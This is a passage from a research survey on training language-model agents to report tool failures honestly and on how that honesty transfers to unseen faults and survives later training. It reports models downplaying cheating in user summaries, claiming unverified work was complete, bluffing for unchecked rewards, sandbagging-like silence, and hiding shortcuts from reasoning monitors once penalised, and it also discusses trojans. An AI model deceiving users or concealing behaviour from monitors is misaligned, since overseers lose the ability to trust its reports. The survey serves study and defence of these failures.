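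The UK AI Security Institute also gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol often played down its cheating or left it out in its summaries for the user, while describing the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning.

A monitor can detect such reasoning, but the model doesn't always produce it. OpenAI found that monitors reading only Sol's reasoning caught fewer failures on tests with flaky tools and impossible coding tasks. In the cases they missed, the model often recognised that its tools were unavailable, but assumed the problem was temporary or even intended to disclose it. It might still present unverified work as complete in its final answer. The rate of flagged reasoning can therefore fall by more than honesty improves.

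### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, returns to two of the original situations. One test counts misleading statements in final reports on coding tasks, including false claims of finished or verified work. The other gives the model a question that requires a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts the answers that fail to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older models failed several times as often:

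| Older model compared with newer model | Misleading coding reports | Broken search not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times as often | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | More than 3 times | Nearly 3 times |

These are large improvements, but the ratios don't show how often the newer models still fail. A tenfold reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna on slightly revised versions of the tasks, so the larger ratios for GPT-6 Sol don't prove that it is more honest than Astra. Neither test uses missing images or a strict answer format, so the results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem it found in GPT-5.2.

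A related test checks whether the agent respects warnings and refused access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. Stopping, as Astra did more often, is a better fallback than the credential search described above.

These gains are even harder to attribute to practice on impossible tasks than GPT-5's were, because OpenAI credits changes throughout Astra's development, from the pretraining data to the grading of attempts in RL. OpenAI also used many examples to teach the model how to apply the company's written principles.

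Simulated coding work inside OpenAI also suggests progress. A monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 14.8% of GPT-6 Sol's tasks, down from 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most. But the newer models mention more often in their reasoning that they may be in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.6% of these tasks, GPT-6 Sol in 4.8% and Astra in 8.8%. Astra is also less likely to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning, so a low rate of flags is weaker evidence that it behaves well.

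### Outside tests and other developers

*DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models from several developers on coding, tool use and long tasks, first under neutral conditions and then with inducements to deceive. Across the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 1.5% to 2.2% of neutral cases and 32% to 48% of induced ones. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 4.5% to 11% of neutral cases and 27% to 85% of induced ones. The neutral figures alone would make both models look fairly honest. The paper did not test any GPT-6 model, so it is unclear whether the improvements in OpenAI's own tests would persist under similar inducements.

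Other developers have described parts of the same approach. Meituan trained its LongCat model with unreliable tools, but taught it to complete tasks despite the faults, whereas OpenAI rewarded admitting failure. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of finished work. Like OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, this finding compares whole models, so it can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

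## Does the training carry over to failures the model has not seen?

Developers can't inject every fault an agent will meet, so the value of this training depends on how models handle the failures it left out. GPT-5 improved greatly in the situations it had practised and only slightly on other unanswerable questions. Smaller models also showed modest transfer to new tasks, domains and error messages in controlled experiments. Researchers have hardly tested two harder kinds of transfer, from explicit faults to silent ones and from faults that call for a retry to faults that call for something else.

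### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose an agent has learned to retry when a timeout interrupts its reading of a sales file. A test can differ from that training in several ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The task | The same timeout occurs while the agent reads another company's sales file |
| The type of fault | The tool returns a server error instead of a timeout |
| The domain | A timeout occurs while the agent books a flight |
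| The signal | The file stops in June without an error message |
| The right response | A refund tool reports a timeout after it has paid the customer, so a retry would pay twice |

Retrying is still a sensible first move when the task, the domain or the wording of the error changes, so an agent that had only learned to retry could pass all of those tests. Nothing in the truncated file would prompt that agent to retry, and in the refund case retrying does harm. A familiar error can also be presented in a new way, and Woo and colleagues changed how often models retried just by moving an error message to another place in the conversation.

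A gain on unseen failures is easier to judge next to the gain on familiar ones:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{\text{gain on unseen failures}}{\text{gain on familiar failures}}$$

In *Bench2Robust*, RL on retail tasks raised success under faults by 6.3 points on new retail tasks and by 2.7 points on airline bookings, so about 43% of the gain transferred. The closer this share is to 100%, the more it suggests that the model learned a general skill rather than only how to handle its training faults. The measure is rough because one test may leave more room for improvement than another.

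### Domain randomisation

Much of the thinking about transfer comes from robotics. A robot that practises in a simulator often fails in the real world because the simulator's friction, lighting or weights are slightly wrong. Domain randomisation varies these settings at random, over a range wide enough that it probably includes the real values. Akkaya and colleagues, who trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, also widened the range as the hand improved. NoisyAgent uses a similar gradual schedule.

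In symbols, the trainer looks for the model settings $\theta$ that give the highest average reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\,[R(\theta, \xi)]$$

Here $\xi$ is one version of the environment, $P$ is the range from which the trainer draws versions, and $R$ is the reward. This objective covers only the versions in $P$. If the model also copes with something outside $P$, it does so as a side effect of what it learned from those versions.

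In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to tool-using agents and test for this side effect. They built a benchmark with four groups of disturbances, trained a model on three, and tested it on all four.

The benchmark starts from 199 single-step tasks with known correct tool calls, taken from five existing collections. Zhou and colleagues alter the tasks in 22 ways, most of which they link to a specific problem users had reported in real agent software. In one report, a user's typing error ended up in the name of a tool and crashed the program.

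| Group | What changes | Types | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors or new wording in the request or the tool descriptions | 4 | Under 5 points |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or a similar purpose | 6 | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | Misleading names, costs or response times among similar tools | 6 | About 40 points |
| Transition | A run-time error in place of the first tool result | 6 | About 30 points |

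"Reward" in this table refers to the tools' advertised costs and speeds, not the reward used in training. For example, a user asks for the cheapest option and the agent picks a tool with "Budget" in its name, although the descriptions show that another tool costs less.

The losses are averages over 21 models, and larger models didn't reliably lose less. Run-time errors cost Qwen3-8B 29.3 points and Qwen3-32B 37.7.

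### Training without run-time errors

Zhou and colleagues started from ToolRL, an existing training method that uses GRPO and rewards a model for choosing the right tool and arguments. Their version, ToolRL-DR, keeps the algorithm and the 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, but replaces the roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, drawn evenly from the observation, action and reward groups.

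The training data left out run-time errors because these appear only when a tool runs, whereas the training examples are fixed text. Training still improved how the model handled such errors, although the researchers had expected no improvement. Run-time errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 points for ToolRL-DR, a drop about 27% smaller.

The amount of altered data made no difference here. A second version, trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered examples, lost 23.2 points. Training entirely on altered examples did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks either, although Chen and colleagues' finding that noise in every attempt ruined most of the benefit of training suggested that it might. The alterations in ToolRL-DR never make a task impossible or interrupt it, which may be why training on so many of them did not lower accuracy.

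### How much of the resilience is new?

The 27% figure compares two trained models and leaves out Qwen2.5-3B, the model both started from. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B lost 23.7 points to run-time errors, almost the same as ToolRL-DR. Clean RL increased that loss, and ToolRL-DR mostly avoided the increase.

The size of the gap can mislead, though, because a model that does worse on ordinary tasks has less to lose. Accuracy under errors gives a fuller picture:

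| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | RL on clean examples | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Run-time errors, average | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Login error | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Changed data format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

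Pairing each of the six errors with each of the 199 tasks gives 1,194 tests. The untrained model passed 443, the model trained with RL on clean examples passed 386, and ToolRL-DR passed 492. ToolRL-DR therefore passed 106 more tests than clean RL, but 57 of those only offset the loss from clean training, leaving a net gain of 49 over the untrained model.

ToolRL-DR did about as well as the untrained model after timeouts, rate limits and login errors, and 5 to 10 points better after the other three errors. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so this split is only suggestive. The overall gain of 4 points over the untrained model is also small, and Zhou and colleagues tested for statistical significance only against clean RL. They also compared their single training run with a public model that another team had trained, so chance differences between runs could explain part of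 the gain.

Clean training also made other models less accurate under run-time errors. The original ToolRL recipe raised a smaller Qwen model's ordinary accuracy by 13 points but lowered its accuracy under run-time errors by 4 points. A Llama model gained 11 points and lost 1 on the same measures. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did far more damage, producing a model that got 59.8% of undisturbed tasks right but only 2.1% after a run-time error.

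RL without injected errors doesn't always have this effect. MUA-RL, which trains the model through long exchanges with simulated users, produced models that beat ordinary Qwen3 models under run-time errors at 8 and 32 billion parameters, but not at 14 billion. Still, researchers who measure transfer only against a model trained without injected errors may mistake the repair of training damage for a new skill.

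### A test that always rewards a retry

The benchmark creates a run-time error by intercepting the model's first tool call and returning a fixed error message. The model then gets one more turn and earns credit only if it makes the correct call, so retrying is the right response to all six errors.

Retrying makes sense after a timeout but not after the login error, whose message says the credentials are "invalid or expired". In practice, the same call would fail again, so the agent should tell the user, but a model that does so here scores zero.

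Some models with low scores may have behaved sensibly. Qwen3-8B made the correct call in 66.8% of tests after a timeout but in only 3.5% after a login error, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 62.3% and 9.5%. These models may have recognised that retrying an expired login is pointless, but they may also have made wrong calls. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately for their own comparison. The cleanly trained model failed by making no call in 380 tests and by making a wrong call in 428. ToolRL-DR made no call in 240 and a wrong call in 462. It gave up 140 fewer times, which led to 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had learned to retry more persistently, and the counts support this. But persistence is never a mistake in this test, so the result can't show whether the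 model knows when to stop.

The test is also an easy test of persistence, because the error never returns. In a harder version, a timeout could recur on up to three calls, and the cleanly trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues report no score for ToolRL-DR on this version, which would be a better test of its persistence.

Honesty doesn't affect the score either. In one published example, the cleanly trained model calls a tool to look up a bank balance and, in the same output, tells the user that the balance is $1000. The tool has not returned anything yet, so the model must have made up the figure. The scorer checks only the call, so it marks the output as correct.

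Finally, none of the run-time errors is silent. Zhou and colleagues list several silent faults to add in future, including tools that return plausible but wrong data, outdated results, or a report of success when nothing has changed.

### Leaving out a different group

Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer to reward disturbances, the group with misleading names and costs. They trained one model on only observation and action disturbances, and a second on the same number of examples drawn from all three groups.

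| Training | Accuracy on reward disturbances (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2 |
| Clean examples | 18.8 |
| Observation and action | 23.0 |
| Observation, action and reward | 30.3 |

Compared with clean training, the model gained 4.2 points without seeing any reward disturbances in training (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8). When trained on them, it gained 11.5 points, so about 37% of the gain transferred. This is better evidence than the result for run-time errors because it includes direct training as a comparison. The untrained model also did worse than the cleanly trained one, so the gain can't come from repairing damage done by clean training.

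However, this transfer is between similar kinds of failure. The action and reward groups both add a tool that is easy to confuse with the right one, so a model that learns to read descriptions closely can use that skill in both. Run-time errors have much less in common with the groups used in training.

Some reward tests also have debatable answers. In one, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can call "country_info.capital" or "cou_info.cap". The benchmark accepts only "cou_info.cap". Low accuracy on this group doesn't always mean the agent would have failed the user.

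### An earlier approach: disturbing the model's internal state

Researchers were looking for ways to prepare models for unknown failures before they began to train agents on broken tools. One approach grew out of adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for the small change to an input that harms the model's performance most, and the model trains on the result. Unlike domain randomisation, which uses random variation, adversarial training prepares a model for the worst case the algorithm can find. But a model trained against one kind of attack often remains vulnerable to others.

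Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the attack inside the model. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers that represents the input. Latent adversarial training changes those numbers instead of the input itself:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

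Here $f$ is the part of the model before the chosen layer and $g$ is the part after it. The attacker picks the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on input $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Ordinary adversarial training instead adds the change to the input, computing $g(f(x_i + \delta_i))$.

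The hope is that many different inputs lead to similar internal states. If so, training on disturbed states could prepare a model for failures that nobody has written an example of.

To test this, Casper and colleagues attacked the trained models with methods not used in training. They also implanted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a wrong output, and checked whether later training removed the trojans even though it never showed the model a trigger.

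The method worked best on images. Against 18 new kinds of attack, it improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy by 68% more than adversarial training did. In text classification, its advantage was only about 1%. In text generation, it removed trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans. The results depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the disturbance.

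An equivalent for agents would disturb the model's internal representation of a tool result, so that the model trains on faults no developer thought to write. PALADIN, NoisyAgent, *Bench2Robust* and ToolRL-DR all disturb the text or the tools instead. The small gains in text give little reason to expect much from the idea. But deliberate attacks differ from broken tools, so it might be worth testing directly.

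Later work turned partly to failures that developers can name. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how the method affects a model's refusals and describes a targeted version that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. Casper and colleagues had suggested such a version for failures that developers can foresee. The targeted version gives up part of the original goal, because someone has to choose the behaviour in advance.

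### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

A second line of earlier research examines how models answer when they lack the knowledge to answer well. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these answers depend on the training examples that were already beyond the model's knowledge.

When a model trains on a question it knows something about, it can connect the question to the answer. When it knows nothing relevant, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The result is a single blind guess for all unfamiliar questions:

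$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will default to $P$ on new unfamiliar questions.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. To measure familiarity, they sampled 12 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then compared three training sets:

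| Training answers | Behaviour on new, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, regardless of familiarity | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

The last row matters for anyone writing failure examples, because a model learns when to abstain only if the abstentions fall on questions that this particular model can't answer. A dataset written for one model may therefore suit another badly, much as fixed recovery examples can stop matching a model's current mistakes.

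RL had the same effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when doing so scored 0. With the second scoring, abstaining has the higher expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is below 60%.

Reward models, which are trained to score answers that no program can check, also have default scores for unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were correct answers, it tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. This could undermine failure training, because the reward model might score an invented account of an unfamiliar fault highly.

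Such a default can also spread to easy questions, as it did in *Honesty Is a Race* when the penalty for errors was high.

If agents work the same way, a model will respond to new faults as it was trained to respond to faults it can't handle. ToolRL-DR fits this account, since its training rewarded only correct tool calls and the model responded to new errors with more calls. A model rewarded for reporting faults it can't fix might instead report new ones. Applying the finding to agents is an extrapolation, because Kang and colleagues studied only questions, and their test questions came from the same collections as the training questions.

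The account also suggests why silent faults would be difficult. A model can use its default for unfamiliar situations only if the situation seems unfamiliar, and a sales file that stops in June looks like any other sales file.

### The evidence by level of novelty

Most training methods, including NoisyAgent, have been tested only on new tasks with the kinds of faults seen in training. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied NoisyAgent's noisy tests, calls for more realistic tool faults, such as intermittent failures or failures that occur only with certain inputs.

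Tests with new faults give mixed results. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN kept most of its recovery rate, but the agent could look up remedies for similar errors. In Sakib's experiments, about 24% of the gain transferred to new fault types when every attempt in a group had the same faults, but only about 4% transferred when each attempt had its own.

New domains are hard partly because the same faults lower performance by different amounts in each. In *Bench2Robust*, faults lowered the large model Qwen3-235B's score by 14 to 17 points on retail tasks but by 33.5 points on general function calling. A developer who has tested an agent in one domain therefore can't assume it will handle faults as well in another.

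There is less evidence on whether the training carries over to new reasons to stop. On questions with no definite answer, Arora and colleagues' GracefulRL model barely beat a policy of always abstaining. Sakib tested a false timeout, which calls for something other than a retry, but the reported average combines that case with missing data fields, so it doesn't show the result for the false timeout alone.

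The table places each method at the most demanding level its researchers tested. The gains can't be compared across rows because the tests and baselines differ.

| What was new | Method | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | NoisyAgent | Chen and colleagues | 4 to 5 points above ordinary RL under noise |
| Tasks | LongCat's training with noise | Meituan | 5 to 7 points above RL without noise |
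| Tasks | Fission-GRPO | Zhang and colleagues | 4 points above ordinary GRPO |
| Tasks | ReTerm | Xie and colleagues | 7 points above ordinary GRPO |
| Tasks | Recoveries from AI agents' errors | Bu and colleagues | 19.5% success after an error, against 10.4% with ordinary demonstrations |
| Little; replays of known mistakes | PivotOPD | He and colleagues | About nine times as many recoveries as the original model |
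| Questions | "I don't know" labels on unfamiliar questions | Kang and colleagues | More abstention as questions became less familiar |
| Fault types | PALADIN | Vuddanti and colleagues | 90% to 97% of the recovery rate kept, with help from the lookup |
| Fault types | Shared faults | Sakib | 2.5 points on new faults, against 10.4 on trained ones |
| Fault types | ToolRL-DR | Zhou and colleagues | 4 points above the untrained model, 9 above clean RL |
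| Attack types | Latent adversarial training | Casper and colleagues | Large gains on images, about 1% in text classification |
| Domains | RL on retail tasks | *Bench2Robust* | 1 to 3 points, against 6 on new retail tasks |
| Domains | RLCR | Damani and colleagues | Calibration gap halved to 0.21, against 0.03 on familiar questions |
| Reasons to stop | GracefulRL | Arora and colleagues | F1 of 0.68, against about 0.62 for always abstaining |
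| Reasons to stop | GPT-5's impossible tasks | OpenAI | 16% fewer failures to abstain than o3, against 64% to 90% less deception in trained situations |
| Silent faults after training on explicit ones only | None of the above | None | No reported test |

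## Do honest failure reports survive further training?

After a model learns to admit failure, developers usually train it further to improve its mathematics, coding or tool use, often rewarding only success. In small open models, honest reports sometimes survive this stage and sometimes almost disappear, even when researchers repeat the same training recipe. When the training also rewards claims that nobody checks, the loss of honest reports is more predictable, and developers can estimate the risk beforehand.

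### Teaching the report, then rewarding only success

The most direct test is in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, September 2026). Its main task is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must use each of four numbers once to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 24, then 7 × 3 + 5 − 2 is a right answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To write a failure report, they took a model's real search on a puzzle with an unreachable target, stopped it after at least eight attempts, and added a short ending that admitted the failure. They then tested the model on 20 puzzles that it had previously failed and honestly reported failing, and it admitted 67.7% of its failures.

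The researchers then trained the model for 300 RL updates, using a version of GRPO that rewarded only correct solutions, so a wrong answer received no reward whether or not the model admitted it was wrong. They ran this stage 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the random sampling.

They repeated the experiment with other models and with a second task, which was to find the shortest path across a small grid with blocked squares. A valid route that was longer than necessary counted as a failure.

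| Model and task | Runs | Tasks solved (%) | Failures admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49 | 26–90 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49 | 7–90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61 | 0–99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56 | 0–77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62 | 6–63 |

In the first row, the average fell only slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%, but ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it. A developer who trained the model once could therefore have ended up with a very honest model or a mostly silent one. They could not have told which from the share of puzzles solved, because it was almost uncorrelated with the share of failures admitted.

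The 32-billion-parameter model wasn't fine-tuned on failure reports. Its prompt included an instruction to write them instead, so the variation doesn't depend on how the model learned to report.

When a model didn't admit a failure, it either gave a wrong answer without comment or claimed that the answer was right. False claims made up 9% to 28% of failures in the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown runs and 2% to 59% in the 7-billion-parameter ones. One model wrote "Yes! Verify:" and some sums that reached the target of 10, then submitted an expression equal to 15.

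A few runs continued for longer. After 600 updates, the detector found admissions in 3.9%, 0% and 0% of failures in three runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, and in 0% to 92% of failures in five runs with 7-billion-parameter models. Some of this decline may be a change of wording, because the detector looks for set phrases such as "unable to find". In one run with a Gemma model, it found admissions in 0.4% of failures, while a broader detector found them in 88.6%.

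Some models were more stable. Phi-4 kept reporting most of its failures, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied much less, although Feng and colleagues trained only a few copies of each.

### How the same recipe produces different models

Suppose three of eight attempts at a puzzle succeed. Feng and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375, whether it ends honestly or with a false claim. The reward therefore favors neither ending, and small accidents during training can push the model toward either.

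Those accidents can be tiny. In one experiment, the researchers kept the puzzles and the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of calculations, which slightly alters the rounding. Across six ways of splitting the batch, the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another experiment, they saved a model halfway through RL and continued training it ten times with different random sampling. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%, though most tests had a much smaller spread.

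The researchers also taught the model a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When the phrase appeared in a random half of the fine-tuning examples, its frequency after RL ranged from 0% to 90%. When it depended on a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after RL. A behaviour seems to last better when it has a clear cue. If the same holds for agents, reports of explicit faults may survive further training better than reports of silent faults, because an error message is a visible cue.

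### Starting the report for the model

Feng and colleagues also investigated where the report fails. They cut off failed Countdown responses just after the last attempt and let the model continue. In some tests they inserted a blank line after the cut, because the admission began in a new paragraph in the fine-tuning examples.

In the main set of runs, models admitted 71% of failures normally, 76% when restarted with nothing added, and 83% after the blank line. The blank line also cut the spread between runs by more than half. Telling the model that its attempt was wrong made no consistent further difference. Supplying the first two words of the report added another 14 percentage points, and supplying the first third added 17. Two 7-billion-parameter models that seldom admitted failure did so in 97% and 100% of cases once they were given enough of the report's opening.

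RL therefore hadn't erased the models' ability to write an admission. In many runs, the model had become less likely to start one, and telling it that it had failed wasn't enough to restore the habit. This may help explain why compulsory status fields worked so well for Sethi and colleagues, since a field forces the model to begin a report. The experiment can't show whether a model that didn't report its mistake had detected it. The blank line is also specific to this training format, and the models would almost never have produced it there on their own.

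### When a reward favours bluffing

In Countdown, a wrong answer earns no reward, so the reward doesn't favour hiding the error. Other reward functions give credit for some false claims. *Honesty Is a Race*, released in November 2026, derives a threshold for when training with such a reward leads a model to bluff.

In its code task, the model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can confirm the answer "correct", because the tests might miss a bug. The model therefore receives a reward of $b$ for any "correct" answer, without a check, and $r$ for "buggy" with a working counterexample. On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always gets $b$.

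If the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, trying to find one has an expected reward of $pr$. Honesty pays better when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models tested, a 3-billion-parameter coder, had a $p$ of 0.735. Suppose $r$ is 1 and a group contains four bluffs and four honest attempts:

| Payment for "correct", $b$ | Ratio $pr/b$ | Average advantage of a bluff | Average advantage of an honest attempt |
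|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

With $b$ at 0.8, training favours the bluff even though the model can find most of the bugs.

This simple rule leaves out the correct functions in the training data. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions. The full condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

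$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull from the correct functions. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for those functions. For both code models, honesty should rise from the start only if $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. If the ratio is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should fall first and recover later.

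The title refers to a race because the success rate also changes during training. The main experiments use logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. If it answers that the statement doesn't follow, it must list everything that does, and a program checks the list. Answering that it does follow earns $b$ even without a valid proof.

In four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. But the model's success rate at writing valid lists also rose, from 77% to about 86%. This raised the ratio to about 1.06, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. A control rewarded honest answers at random, at the original success rate, so the model gained nothing by writing better lists. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

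### Testing the threshold

The researchers looked for the threshold in seven settings. A run survived if the model gave the honest answer in at least 60% of the relevant cases at the end, and collapsed if it did so in at most 20%. "Extra training" means a preliminary phase that rewarded only checked answers.

| Setting | $p$ before RL | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio at which all runs survived |
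|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step logic | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step logic, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step logic | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step logic, extra training | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The threshold for code is uncertain because the runs at 1.25 first fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended.

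Rewarding the honest answer too much caused a different error, in which the two code models failed to recognise correct functions as correct. At a ratio of 3, they recognised 45% and 52% of these functions, down from 80% and 74% before RL. At a ratio of 2, they recognised 79% and 78%. For the coder with $r$ at 1, a ratio of 2 means setting $b$ at about 0.37.

The experiments used small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and short training runs (30 to 200 updates). Every code result comes from a single run, as do most of the ratios in the table. Still, a rule that needs only one measurement before training did well across quite different tasks.

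The collapsed logic models also seemed to still encode whether a statement followed from the rules, though they no longer reported it. Before RL, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict this from the model's internal activity. When they applied the classifier to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time.

### A check before training, and a safer schedule

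To calculate $pr/b$, developers can sample the model's honest attempts and measure how many the program accepts. *Honesty Is a Race* recommends keeping the ratio above 1 with some margin, but below the level at which the model starts rejecting correct work.

If the planned reward fails this check, a developer can start with a higher one, keep checking the honest answers so that the model improves, and switch to the planned reward once the current success rate puts its ratio above 1. For the three-step logic puzzles, the planned reward for a valid honest answer was 1.39 times the reward for a bluff. With a success rate of 0.66, the ratio was 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92. Extra training raised the success rate to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07.

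Three runs that followed this schedule stayed at or above 67% honest reports and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs that used the planned reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended at 20% to 47%. All three successful runs began from the same model that had received extra training, so they are not fully independent tests of the schedule.

The rule fits some failure reports better than others. An agent that says a sales file is incomplete can cite a last entry dated 30 June as evidence, which a program can check. "I could not solve this" comes with no similar evidence to check. In the school mathematics test, "I don't know" was the unchecked answer with a guaranteed reward, and the rule predicted that the model would abstain too often if the penalty for an error exceeded $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3 points.

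### Google's accidental penalty

A reward can also teach a model to stop mentioning its bad behaviour while the behaviour itself gets worse. Google saw this in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

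| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

The 61% figure measures wording, not shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model discussed fell less steeply, from 88.8% to 63.6%. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

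Scoring an agent's final reports to the user carries a risk similar to that of scoring its reasoning. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a set of tests with a shortcut, but the grader deducts half a point if its report mentions the shortcut. Training would then favour hiding the shortcut, and a developer who read only the reports would think the agent had improved.

If training rewards every admission of failure, a model could earn points by reporting failures that never happened. Using tasks with known obstacles, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, reduces this risk.

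### Keeping failure in the training mix

One remedy is to keep including tasks that call for an honest failure report, and to reward the model for giving one. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that supports this. They found that RL made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals.

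Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding admissions directly. On Countdown, this could create or recover honest reports as long as the model still produced some. On coding tasks, it failed once the model had stopped reporting, because RL had no honest reports to reinforce. A developer should therefore keep failure tasks in training from the start, since adding them after the reports have disappeared may be too late. This evidence is thin, with only three Countdown runs, all using the same random seed.

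When a developer can't write a reward for honest reports, another option is to penalise the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. Feng and colleagues applied this penalty only to attempts that followed the required format but gave a wrong answer. For each word, it is

$$\beta\,(e^{d} - d - 1), \qquad d = \log\frac{\text{probability before RL}}{\text{probability now}}$$

The penalty is zero if the word's probability hasn't changed. If the probability has halved, $d$ is about 0.69 and the penalty is about $0.31\beta$. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04.

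| Setting | Spread between runs, no penalty (points) | Spread with penalty (points) | Change in tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 | 8.9 | −6.0 |
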